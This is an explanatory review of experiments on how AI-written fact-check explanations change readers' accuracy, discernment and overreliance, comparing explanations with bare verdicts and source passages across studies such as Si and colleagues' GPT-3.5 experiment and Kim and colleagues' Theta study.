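# How AI-written fact-check explanations affect human belief and overreliance

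## What verdict explanations are and how their effect on readers is measured

An AI fact-checking system takes a claim, such as a news headline, and returns a verdict of true, false or undecided. If the system runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to generate text, it can also write a short explanation of the reasons for its verdict. This is called a verdict explanation, or explanation for short, and a verdict without one is a bare verdict. Researchers have run a growing number of experiments on how explanations affect readers, because explanations can help readers judge a claim but may also persuade them of a wrong verdict. Most of the early experiments used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, older OpenAI models whose error rates no longer represent current models, but how readers respond to errors is still an open question.

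### One claim, with and without reasons

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) presented eight claims to 208 online participants, including "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics." Their system, which ran on the mid-sized open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, incorrectly labeled this claim true, with 73% certainty.

A reader who sees only the verdict has the word "true", a percentage, and their own knowledge of tea bags. The explanation adds details from the two source passages behind the verdict. It cites 20–30% plastic in the mesh bags that most brands use, 11.6 billion microplastics from a single bag, and possible damage to human cells. But these details support a different claim, that *most* tea bags contain microplastics, and only a reader who pauses at the words "vast majority" is likely to notice the difference.

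The answer is clear from the passages. One contains the sentence "Yes, but not all tea bags", but the explanation starts quoting at the next sentence. The other passage refers to "some tea bags". When the researchers had the model explain its *uncertainty* about the same claim, it did quote the sentence about "not all tea bags". The original explanation also leaves out that both passages read like marketing copy from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags, which a reader might want to know.

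Explanations can also reveal an error. Another of the eight claims was that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football tournament. The system wrongly judged this claim true as well, but its explanation quoted a passage that places Ronaldo "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". A reader who notices that quotation can reject the verdict without checking another source. An explanation is therefore partly an argument for the verdict and partly a sample of the evidence, and its effect depends on which one the reader pays attention to.

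Outside the laboratory, people now encounter AI-written verdict explanations mostly in search results, in chatbots and under social media posts. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of survey respondents in nine countries had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the past week. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60% of US adults said in a February 2026 survey that they read them. Fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10%, though a third of those users ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is. On X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February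 and September 2025.

Few of these readers see anything like the tea-bag passages. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined Grok's answers to verification requests from January and February 2026 and found that 30.4% named or linked a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Even when answers include links, many people don't follow them. In *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), 28% of people who had seen AI search answers said they rarely or never click through. Experiments that compare explanations with sources, such as a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT explanations with Wikipedia passages, are therefore relevant to everyday use.

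### Accuracy and discernment

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of claims that people judge correctly. Their accuracy without help, called unaided accuracy, is the baseline for everything else. Accuracy is a limited measure because it depends on the mix of claims. If ten headlines are true and thirty are false, a person who disbelieves all forty scores 75% without distinguishing true headlines from false ones.

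Discernment corrects for this. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, define it as the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines the person believes. Take an invented reader who sees 20 of each and believes 14 of the true ones and 6 of the false ones:

14/20 − 6/20 = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

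A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who believes everything, or nothing, scores 0. (With equal numbers of true and false headlines, accuracy is simply half of one plus discernment, here 70%.)

Now suppose that a fact-checking tool makes this reader warier, so that they believe only 10 of the true headlines and 2 of the false ones. Belief in falsehoods has dropped by two thirds, which would look impressive on its own, but discernment is 0.50 − 0.10, still 0.40. The reader has become more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Losing belief in true headlines is a practical worry because people doubt true things quite often. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a true or false verdict on a questioned post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. That figure relies on Grok's own verdicts, but a second AI system agreed with roughly four in five of the verdicts Wack and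 Warren rechecked.

### Reliance on right and wrong verdicts

Discernment describes the reader's judgments without accounting for the AI's advice. To measure reliance on that advice, researchers compare each judgment with the AI's verdict. Overreliance is accepting a wrong verdict, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed metric.

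An average over all claims can hide a large rise in overreliance. In the invented example below, the AI is right on 80 of 100 claims, and a reader who rejects a verdict gives the opposite answer.

| | Bare verdict | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Claims judged correctly (of 100) | 68 | 74 |

Accuracy rises by six points, so the explanation would look like a success if a study reported only the bottom row. But overreliance also rises, from 40% to 70%. The explanation mostly made readers agree with the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right.

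The size of the gain, and even its direction, therefore depends on the AI's accuracy in the experiment. If *p* is the share of verdicts that are right, *a* the share of right verdicts that readers accept and *b* the share of wrong verdicts that they accept, then

reader accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

In the table, the explanation raises *a* by 0.15 and *b* by 0.30. These changes cancel out when the AI is right two times in three. When the AI is right less often than that, the explanation lowers reader accuracy overall. With an AI that is right half the time, accuracy would fall from 65% to 57.5%. Experimenters often set *p* by picking the claims, so a result such as "explanations improved accuracy" may reflect that choice as much as anything about readers. Results split by whether the AI was right are not directly affected by this choice, although readers who see many errors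 may grow warier.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the overall rate at which people follow the AI doesn't show how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. A reader who accepts 80 of 100 verdicts from the AI in the table could have accepted exactly the 80 right ones and scored 100%, or accepted all 20 wrong ones and 60 right ones and scored 60%.

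*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in real data. Explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately, they found no measurable difference in how far explanations moved people to follow each, so the higher score was not evidence that explanations had helped anyone spot bad advice.

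### Agreement with the AI and error caused by the AI

A reader who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake without it. Many people would call the tea-bag claim true with no help from the AI. If 60 of 100 readers judge it true after seeing the wrong verdict and its explanation, the overreliance rate is 60%, but that rate doesn't measure how many of those errors the AI caused.

To measure the AI's effect, an experiment can randomly assign some readers to see only the claim. If 35 of 100 readers in this no-help group judge the claim true, the AI accounts for a net 25 of the 60 who did so after seeing its verdict and explanation. Separating the effect of the explanation requires another group that sees only the verdict. If 50 of 100 readers in that group judge the claim true, the verdict accounts for 15 of the 25 and the explanation for the other 10. DeVerna and colleagues included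 a no-help group in their test of chatbot checks of headlines. A study without one can measure how often readers agreed with a wrong verdict, but provides little evidence of why.

Group comparisons, however, measure only net effects. An explanation that misled 30 readers and kept 5 others from making a mistake would show the same net increase of 25 mistaken readers as one that misled 25 and helped nobody.

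A before-and-after design tracks how each person's answers change. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had each participant rate a headline, question a chatbot about it, and rate it again. Because the first answer is recorded, researchers can define overreliance more strictly, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does, by counting only cases where a person switched from a right answer after wrong AI advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people switch when the advice is right. Ideally both equal 1, but they can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations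 that only listed features. Compared with no explanation, they also made people more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice.

The before-and-after design has its own limitations. When a reader's first answer already matches the verdict, no switch is possible and the ratios exclude the case, even though the explanation may have made a mistaken reader more certain. A second rating may also change simply because the person has had more time to think, so a no-help group is useful even here. Warren and colleagues describe asking for a first answer, or "cognitive forcing", as a technique for reducing overreliance, since people who have committed to an answer tend to examine the advice more closely. Experiments that use it could therefore understate how readily people accept an AI answer at the top of a search page, where nobody asks for their opinion first.

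*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for collecting the first answer because it lets researchers calculate the best a person could have done by combining their own knowledge with the AI's advice. This is a more demanding standard than beating the person's unaided accuracy.

Definitions differ so much that overreliance rates from different studies are often not comparable. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests for excessive reliance. Under the loosest, people overrely if they accept advice more often than the system is right. With the explanation, the readers in the table accept 82 of 100 verdicts from an AI that is right on 80, so by this test they overrely only slightly, even though they accept 14 of its 20 errors.

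### Belief, sharing and trust

Studies also differ in what they ask readers. DeVerna and colleagues asked whether a headline was accurate, yes or no. Researchers can calculate discernment directly from these answers, but the answers miss changes in confidence that don't change the answer. For example, a reader whose confidence in the tea-bag claim falls from 90% to 60% still answers "yes". A rating of how strongly someone believes a claim captures that fall, but it can make an effect look more consequential than it is if many readers shift slightly and few change their minds.

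Warren and colleagues instead had participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Someone who thinks the verdict is probably right may still choose research, so this measure tends to record caution where a true/false question would record agreement.

Willingness to share is a less direct measure of belief. People share headlines that amuse or alarm them, and don't share many that they believe. Prompting people to think about accuracy also changes what they then choose to share, so DeVerna and colleagues asked separate groups about belief and sharing. When a study asks the same person both questions, its sharing results partly reflect the effect of that prompt.

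Studies in this literature use "trust" to refer to two different things. He and colleagues measured trust in the *headline*, on a five-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust, which is close to a measure of belief. Other studies measure trust in the *AI system*, an attitude that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway, or trust it without much thought because it tends to agree with them.

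Simon's survey suggests that trust and reliance can be only loosely related in ordinary use. Three quarters of the people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, but only 21% said they used AI because its information was more reliable, while 64% cited speed and ease. People who use a tool because it is quick may accept its wrong verdicts whether or not they would rate it as trustworthy, and an explanation that improves the rating may not change which verdicts they accept. The same caution applies to what *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* calls intended reliance, a person's stated willingness to use a system for later decisions, because researchers can record it without seeing how the person responds to a wrong answer.

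## Reading an AI explanation compared with reading the sources

People who doubt a claim can ask an AI system about it or find and read sources. Reading sources takes longer, so it matters how much it improves accuracy, and on which claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving some people AI explanations and others the Wikipedia passages those explanations were based on. They generated the explanations with GPT-3.5 in July and August 2023, and they report readers' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

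### Five groups and 200 difficult claims

The claims came from a game. Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021), in *Fool Me Twice*, had players write a true or false statement from a random Wikipedia page, which other players then tried to tell apart from a second statement against the clock. Guessers paid points to see evidence, and the points they gave up went to the writer. Writers therefore did best with claims that sounded plausible either way and that only the evidence could settle. (The players were Google employees, although Si and colleagues describe them as crowdworkers.)

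Si and colleagues sampled 200 of the resulting 12,968 claims. Half of the 200 were true, and each takes at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. One true example is "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons." People find such claims harder to judge than most news headlines, so the results apply more to hard factual questions than to everyday misinformation.

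Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, for a total of 1,600 judgments. The paper incorrectly lists the product 20 × 16 × 5 as 1,500.

One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant. These averaged 188 words each, and only the top one was open until participants clicked on the others. A third group saw the claims with a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from those ten paragraphs. A fourth saw a two-sided explanation, with one text arguing that the claim was true and another that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the kind of explanation the third group saw.

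GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims when it had the passages and 59.5% when it didn't. People with no help scored 59%, about the same as GPT-3.5 without the passages. Reading the passages raised people's accuracy to 73% and reading the explanations raised it to 74%, a difference well within chance. Readers were much faster with the explanations, spending 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with the passages, or about 20 minutes compared with 50 for a set of 20 claims.

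On average, people who read the explanation were as accurate as those who read the sources, and they took 40% of the time. But they would have scored slightly higher, about 78%, by copying every AI verdict, so thinking about the explanations did not help them improve on the AI's own answers.

### Right and wrong explanations

The averages combine very different results for claims the AI judged correctly and claims it judged incorrectly. In the table below, "AI right" and "AI wrong" indicate whether GPT-3.5's verdict in the ordinary explanation was correct. Three of the groups never saw that verdict, but the table sorts their answers the same way to show how well people did on the same claims without it.

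| What readers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

(The last two overall figures are averages of the split results, weighted for an AI that is right 78% of the time.)

Readers judged claims more accurately with a correct AI explanation than in any other condition except the one that added passages to the same explanation. When the explanation was wrong, they accepted its verdict 65% of the time, which made them less accurate than chance. People who saw only the claim misjudged 51% of the same claims, so the AI accounts for a net 14 points of that overreliance. How much of this came from the AI's reasons can't be determined from the study, because no group saw the verdict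 alone.

The paper reports the 14-point drop as significant but doesn't give the test. Its other p-values match one-tailed tests, which are more lenient. A two-tailed test based on the reported spreads gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the drop and about 0.03 for the 19-point gap between explanations and passages. So the study gives fairly good evidence that wrong explanations leave readers worse off than passages would, and weaker evidence that they leave readers worse off than no help.

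When describing how they had reached each judgment, participants who accepted wrong verdicts often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely stopped to look harder at the wrong ones.

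When readers caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled it false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant wrote, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

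Readers can spot a contradiction like that without knowing who Hughes was, so it is a valuable clue for those with no background. A better model would probably contradict itself less often, leaving readers with fewer such clues. The percentage also rests on very few cases. About 70 of the group's 320 judgments concerned wrong verdicts, readers got about 25 of those right, and self-contradiction explains about ten of the 25.

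Readers rejected 13% of the correct verdicts, and in 46.4% of these cases they relied on memory or a guess. One participant who had toured Alcatraz misremembered a false claim about a music room for well-behaved inmates as true.

### Arguing both sides, or adding the passages

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a two-sided explanation, which gives the reader two arguments to compare instead of a ready-made answer. It raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the ordinary explanation was right.

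The fall happened because GPT-3.5 could argue quite well for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins were the third-highest total in history. The text against the claim correctly had him fifth, but the text for it simply included the statement that he was third, with an attribution to Wikipedia. A reader with only these two texts cannot check which ranking is right.

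In 41.8% of cases, participants chose the side they found more convincing. In another 26.9%, they noticed that both texts supported the same answer, sometimes because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue its assigned side. A model that could argue either side competently wouldn't give them that hint. Overall, the two-sided group did no better than the passages group. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar trade-off with a debate format, which didn't mislead people when the AI was wrong but didn't help them when it was right.

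The other remedy was to show the passages and the explanation together. Accuracy stayed at 87% when the explanation was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation alone. The paper's introduction describes this as a significant reduction in overreliance, but its results section reports that the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Readers took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone, so adding the explanation saved no time.

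Most participants in this group wrote that they had judged from the passages, and the passages were the reason in 63.5% of the cases where they caught a wrong verdict. But they did worse on claims with wrong verdicts than people who had the passages and no explanation (43% against 54%), though that gap could also be due to chance. The abstract's conclusion that the combination has no complementary benefits is too strong for groups of this size. The combination's weighted average, about 77%, is the highest of the five groups, and the study had little power to detect an advantage of a few points. Later work has been more favorable to the combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not increase overreliance when Warren and colleagues let readers open evidence beside a verdict.

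### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether explanations beat passages depends on *p*, the share of right verdicts. Weighting each group's accuracy on the two kinds of claim by *p* and 1 − *p*, as in the earlier formula for reader accuracy, gives these expected accuracies:

explanation: 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

passages: 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

no help: 0.61*p* + 0.49(1 − *p*)

Compared with reading passages, reading AI explanations raises people's accuracy by 0.08 on claims the AI gets right and lowers it by 0.19 on claims it gets wrong. If *p* is the share of claims the AI gets right, these effects cancel out when 0.08*p* = 0.19(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.19/0.27, or about 0.70. Compared with no help, explanations raise accuracy by 0.26 and lower it by 0.14, so the effects cancel out at *p* = 0.14/0.40 = 0.35.

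GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, not far above the first of these thresholds, which is why the two groups' average accuracy was so close. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same formulas give a reader accuracy of 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. If it were right 60% of the time, reader accuracy would be 66% with explanations and 69% with passages.

The threshold of 0.70 is a rough estimate. With 16 people in each group, the gain of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.05. Raising or lowering the gain by up to one standard error, with everything else fixed, puts the threshold anywhere from 0.59 to 0.86. The data also don't rule out a gain of zero, in which case explanations would never lead to higher accuracy than passages.

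*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment, gives a similar figure, though. In it, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, using either the full article, three retrieved passages or an AI explanation. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong, so *p* was 0.70, the value at which the 2023 results predict a tie. Accuracy was 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, and the differences between the three groups were not significant.

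Average accuracy was again similar, but the two groups behaved differently. Explanation readers accepted 86.5% of the answers and passage readers 64.7%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that explanation readers accepted about 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while passage readers accepted about 84% and 19%. The same arithmetic gives a threshold of about 0.74, the share of right answers above which explanation readers would be more accurate than passage readers. Readers were more accurate with the full article than with the passages, and the threshold for that comparison is about 0.82.

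Irons and colleagues probably increased reliance by telling participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had instead prompted that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one. Participants who thought they were reading an independent check had more reason to accept it than someone reading an ordinary explanation would.

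### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that readers trust the AI equally whatever its accuracy, which can be unrealistic. For example, the threshold of 0.35 implies that people would do no worse with a checker that is wrong on almost two thirds of true-or-false claims than with no help. Anyone who used such a checker for long would presumably notice its errors and stop believing it.

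People who find an AI reliable may stop examining its reasons. They would then catch fewer than 35% of its errors, but would also reject fewer of its right verdicts. If they accepted every verdict, their accuracy would equal the AI's, *p*, which is higher than that of people reading the passages once *p* exceeds about 0.72. Growing trust in a good AI therefore needn't lower average accuracy, but it does mean that hardly anyone catches the errors that remain. Jain and colleagues found that the effects of AI help also changed as people became better at checking facts themselves.

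The formulas also assume that the claims the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest, but in this study they were harder. Among people who did not see GPT-3.5's verdicts, those with no help scored 61% on the claims it got right and 49% on the claims it got wrong, and those with passages scored 79% and 54%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this pattern for a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on a mixed set of difficult tasks. The model was wrong on 31% of the items, and people were right on fewer than a third of those, compared with about half of all items.

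This changes the threshold if a better model checks the same 200 claims. Passage readers never see the model's verdicts, so their accuracy stays at 73% rather than rising with *p* as in the formula. If explanation readers still score 87% when the AI is right and 35% when it is wrong, they match passage readers when *p* is about 0.73. The threshold against no help, calculated in the same way, rises from 0.35 to 0.46. The original formulas fit better when the AI stays the same and the mix of claims changes.

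Even this version assumes that explanations of the harder claims persuade and mislead as much as before. A better model's errors may be subtler, with fewer of the contradictions that helped readers spot GPT-3.5's mistakes, which would make wrong explanations more harmful. The errors may also occur on claims where the passages are confusing, which would make reading the passages a weaker alternative. It is therefore hard to say whether the threshold would rise or fall.

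Current models' accuracy on factual questions is often well above 0.70. Xu and colleagues measured GPT-5-mini at 98.3% on one set of short factual questions and 86.7% on another that requires searching. But an average can hide much lower accuracy on some claims. The fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues built was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. By the arithmetic above, explanations would do better than passages on the full set and worse on those 280. Si and colleagues suggest a tool that shows the explanation when it is likely to be right and the passages when the explanation is likely to be wrong. Such a tool needs a reliable estimate of its own chance of error.

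### Speed and error

When time is short, explanations have the advantage of letting people check more claims. At the speeds in the 2023 study, someone can check about 59 claims in an hour with explanations or 24 with passages. If they have 59 claims to judge in that hour, they get 74% right with explanations. With passages, they get 73% of the first 24 right and have to judge the other 35 without help, at 59% accuracy, for about 65% overall. For many people, the realistic alternative to a quick AI answer is not checking at all, so a threshold closer to the lower one applies to them.

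Explanations, however, concentrate people's mistakes on the claims where the AI is wrong. For 100 claims, of which the AI judges 78 correctly, the split results imply that explanation readers make about 24 mistakes, 14 from accepting wrong verdicts and 10 from rejecting right ones. Passage readers make about 26, 10 on claims the AI would have got wrong and 16 on the others. If many people use the same AI, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which is worse for public debate than the same number of mistakes scattered across different claims.

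Using AI to save time can reduce accuracy much more when the sources are easy to use. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) asked 90 people to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI tool cut the time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On routine comparisons, there was no real difference in accuracy between AI users (95%) and search-engine users (92%). On a comparison that the researchers chose because the AI tended to get it wrong, AI users were right 47% of the time and search-engine users 93%.

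That is a loss of 46 points against a possible gain of 3, so the AI tool would improve overall accuracy only if routine comparisons made up more than about 94% of the total. This threshold is much higher than 0.70 because people with a search engine were already right more than nine times in ten, which left the AI little room to improve accuracy. The AI tool's users didn't notice the problem. They rated its reliability as highly as search-engine users rated their search engine's, and nobody who received a wrong figure asked about that car again.

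How much time an explanation saves also depends on what it replaces. In the 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues, people took 45.8 seconds per answer with the full article, 33.0 with three short passages and 25.4 with an explanation. The passages gave most of the time saving, because people didn't have to search a whole article, and they didn't make people miss more errors. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the kind of help made no measurable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the article, perhaps because explanations are more tempting to rely on when answers take more work to check.

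Participants in Si and colleagues' passage group were spared some of the hardest work, choosing search terms and deciding which sites to believe, and the 2.53 minutes don't include the time this would take. The program had already found ten paragraphs from a fairly dependable source, and the interface highlighted words from the claim. Reading all ten paragraphs at an ordinary speed would take seven or eight minutes, so most participants must have skimmed or left some unopened.

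People who search for themselves may do considerably worse. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments and found that searching online about misinformation could make people more likely to believe it. The 73% score with Wikipedia passages is therefore probably too high as an estimate for people using a search engine. It may be too low in one respect, because the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims, and the instructions discouraged participants from looking further, as people at home can.

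## What an explanation adds to a bare AI verdict

Si and colleagues' experiment had no group that saw only the verdict, so it could not show how much of the overreliance came from GPT-3.5's explanations. Later experiments that tested bare verdicts suggest that explanations make people accept more verdicts, both right and wrong, and do little to help them tell which are right.

### Explanations and sources tested separately

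Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, so Theta's answer works much like a verdict. Each participant saw one answer for every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Nobody learned how accurate Theta was or whether any answer was right.

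The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory. They wrote 32 from facts in two National Geographic Kids books and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a 50-person pilot group got right. One was "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" In the summer of 2024, they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, write one paragraph justifying the right answer to each question and another justifying the wrong one. To make the bare version of each paragraph, they kept the answer and deleted the rest, so the bare and full versions differed only in the explanation.

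| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average for an AI that is right half the time.)

Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. The second increase, taken by itself, could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points. Averaging over the versions with and without sources gives more precise estimates of 8.8 points for right answers and 6.7 for wrong ones, and neither is likely to be due to chance. Because Theta was wrong half the time, the two effects almost cancelled out. People judged 49.6% of questions correctly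 with explanations and 48.6% without.

Participants often accepted wrong answers, even without an explanation, largely because of the choice of questions. Most people in the pilot got these questions wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what a participant would have guessed anyway. The main experiment had no group without AI help, so it can show how much the explanation added but not how many of the mistakes Theta caused.

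Even that estimate may be too high for everyday use, because each participant saw both bare and explained answers. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one called its one-sentence answers incomplete. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from participants penalizing answers that lacked reasons, which people would have less cause to do with a service that never gives them.

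Participants also couldn't tell good justifications from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated justifications for right answers at 5.52 and for wrong answers at 5.51. Explanations raised their confidence after wrong answers from 4.92 to 5.47, and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. This drop in questions matters if asking would have exposed the error, but often it might not have. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people questioned ChatGPT while thinking aloud, then repeated the tasks with suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

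### What the links did

By contrast, sources shown without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers that came with sources, 1.39 minutes compared with 0.89, which suggests that some had found a conflict and were trying to resolve it. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

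But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked judged 37.0% of questions correctly and people who didn't judged 24.2% correctly, compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links probably account for only part of that difference. Those who clicked still got most questions wrong, even though the links were better than many that people see in practice. Kim and colleagues found that all of the links were real and relevant, and that most of the information in them was accurate.

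Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing much of the sources' benefit. This may be because a satisfying explanation makes the links seem unnecessary. Participants clicked on links for 25.0% of right answers with an explanation and 28.2% without one, but the evidence for a real difference is weak (p = 0.086). Warren and colleagues, by contrast, found no added overreliance when readers could open evidence beside an explained verdict.

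Whether to drop the explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. Readers given sources and an explanation were 6.5 points more accurate than readers given only sources when the AI was right, and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong, so the two formats tie when the AI is right about 57% of the time. If readers behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge 74% of questions correctly with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. A service built on a good model therefore has a reason to keep the explanation, even though readers catch more of the model's errors with sources alone.

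### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 it wrote for right answers. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

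When the answer was wrong, readers accepted it 73.2% of the time with no explanation, 83.3% with a consistent explanation, and 69.7% with one that contradicted itself. Consistent explanations raised overreliance by about ten points, more than the overall average suggests. Kim and colleagues also say that contradictory explanations produced less overreliance than no explanation, but a 3.5-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the contradictions removed the explanations' persuasive effect.

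This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions arose on their own in three questions; the researchers didn't add them. People may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable even without the contradictions. But self-contradiction was the most common reason Si and colleagues' participants gave for rejecting a wrong verdict, so the two studies support each other.

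Across the three questions, about seven in ten readers still agreed with an answer that its own explanation contradicted. They could have noticed the problem with skin and lungs by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph, without outside knowledge or arithmetic.

### Crowd workers and journalists

Two studies from 2024 used claims and news stories, which are closer to ordinary fact-checking than trivia questions are. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to judge the truthfulness of statements with and without an LLM's labels and explanations. Workers who saw LLM output tended to rate statements as more truthful than they were, and wrong labels misled them. These findings concern LLM output in general, so they are better evidence of the effect of a wrong verdict than of what an explanation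 adds to it.

Xu, Han and colleagues also found that workers reported lower confidence when they made mistakes by relying on the LLM. If this holds generally, people feel some doubt even as they follow bad advice, and a tool could use that doubt to prompt them to check again. Kim and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since explanations made their participants more confident in both right and wrong answers.

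*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared a bare AI rating with two kinds of explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists to three versions of a simulated AI system. One showed only a truthfulness rating from 0 to 100%. Another added a readability score and highlighted emotional language and passages relevant to the story's credibility. The third instead added a short human-written explanation, which the researchers describe as an idealized version of what a future system might produce. Each participant judged eight news stories before and after seeing the AI's output, which was wrong on two of them.

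Crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% alone to 82% with the AI, which was 75% accurate on its own. Journalists scored 88% alone and 89% with it. These figures combine all three versions, including the bare rating, so they measure the benefit of AI help in general.

The paper concludes that written explanations brought crowd workers close to the journalists' level, but its evidence is thin. It compares crowd workers with journalists within each version, and doesn't report a direct test of whether crowd workers were more accurate with explanations than with the bare rating. The difference between the two groups was not significant with either written explanations (p = 0.32) or the bare rating (p = 0.06). Each version had at most ten journalists, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups performed equally well.

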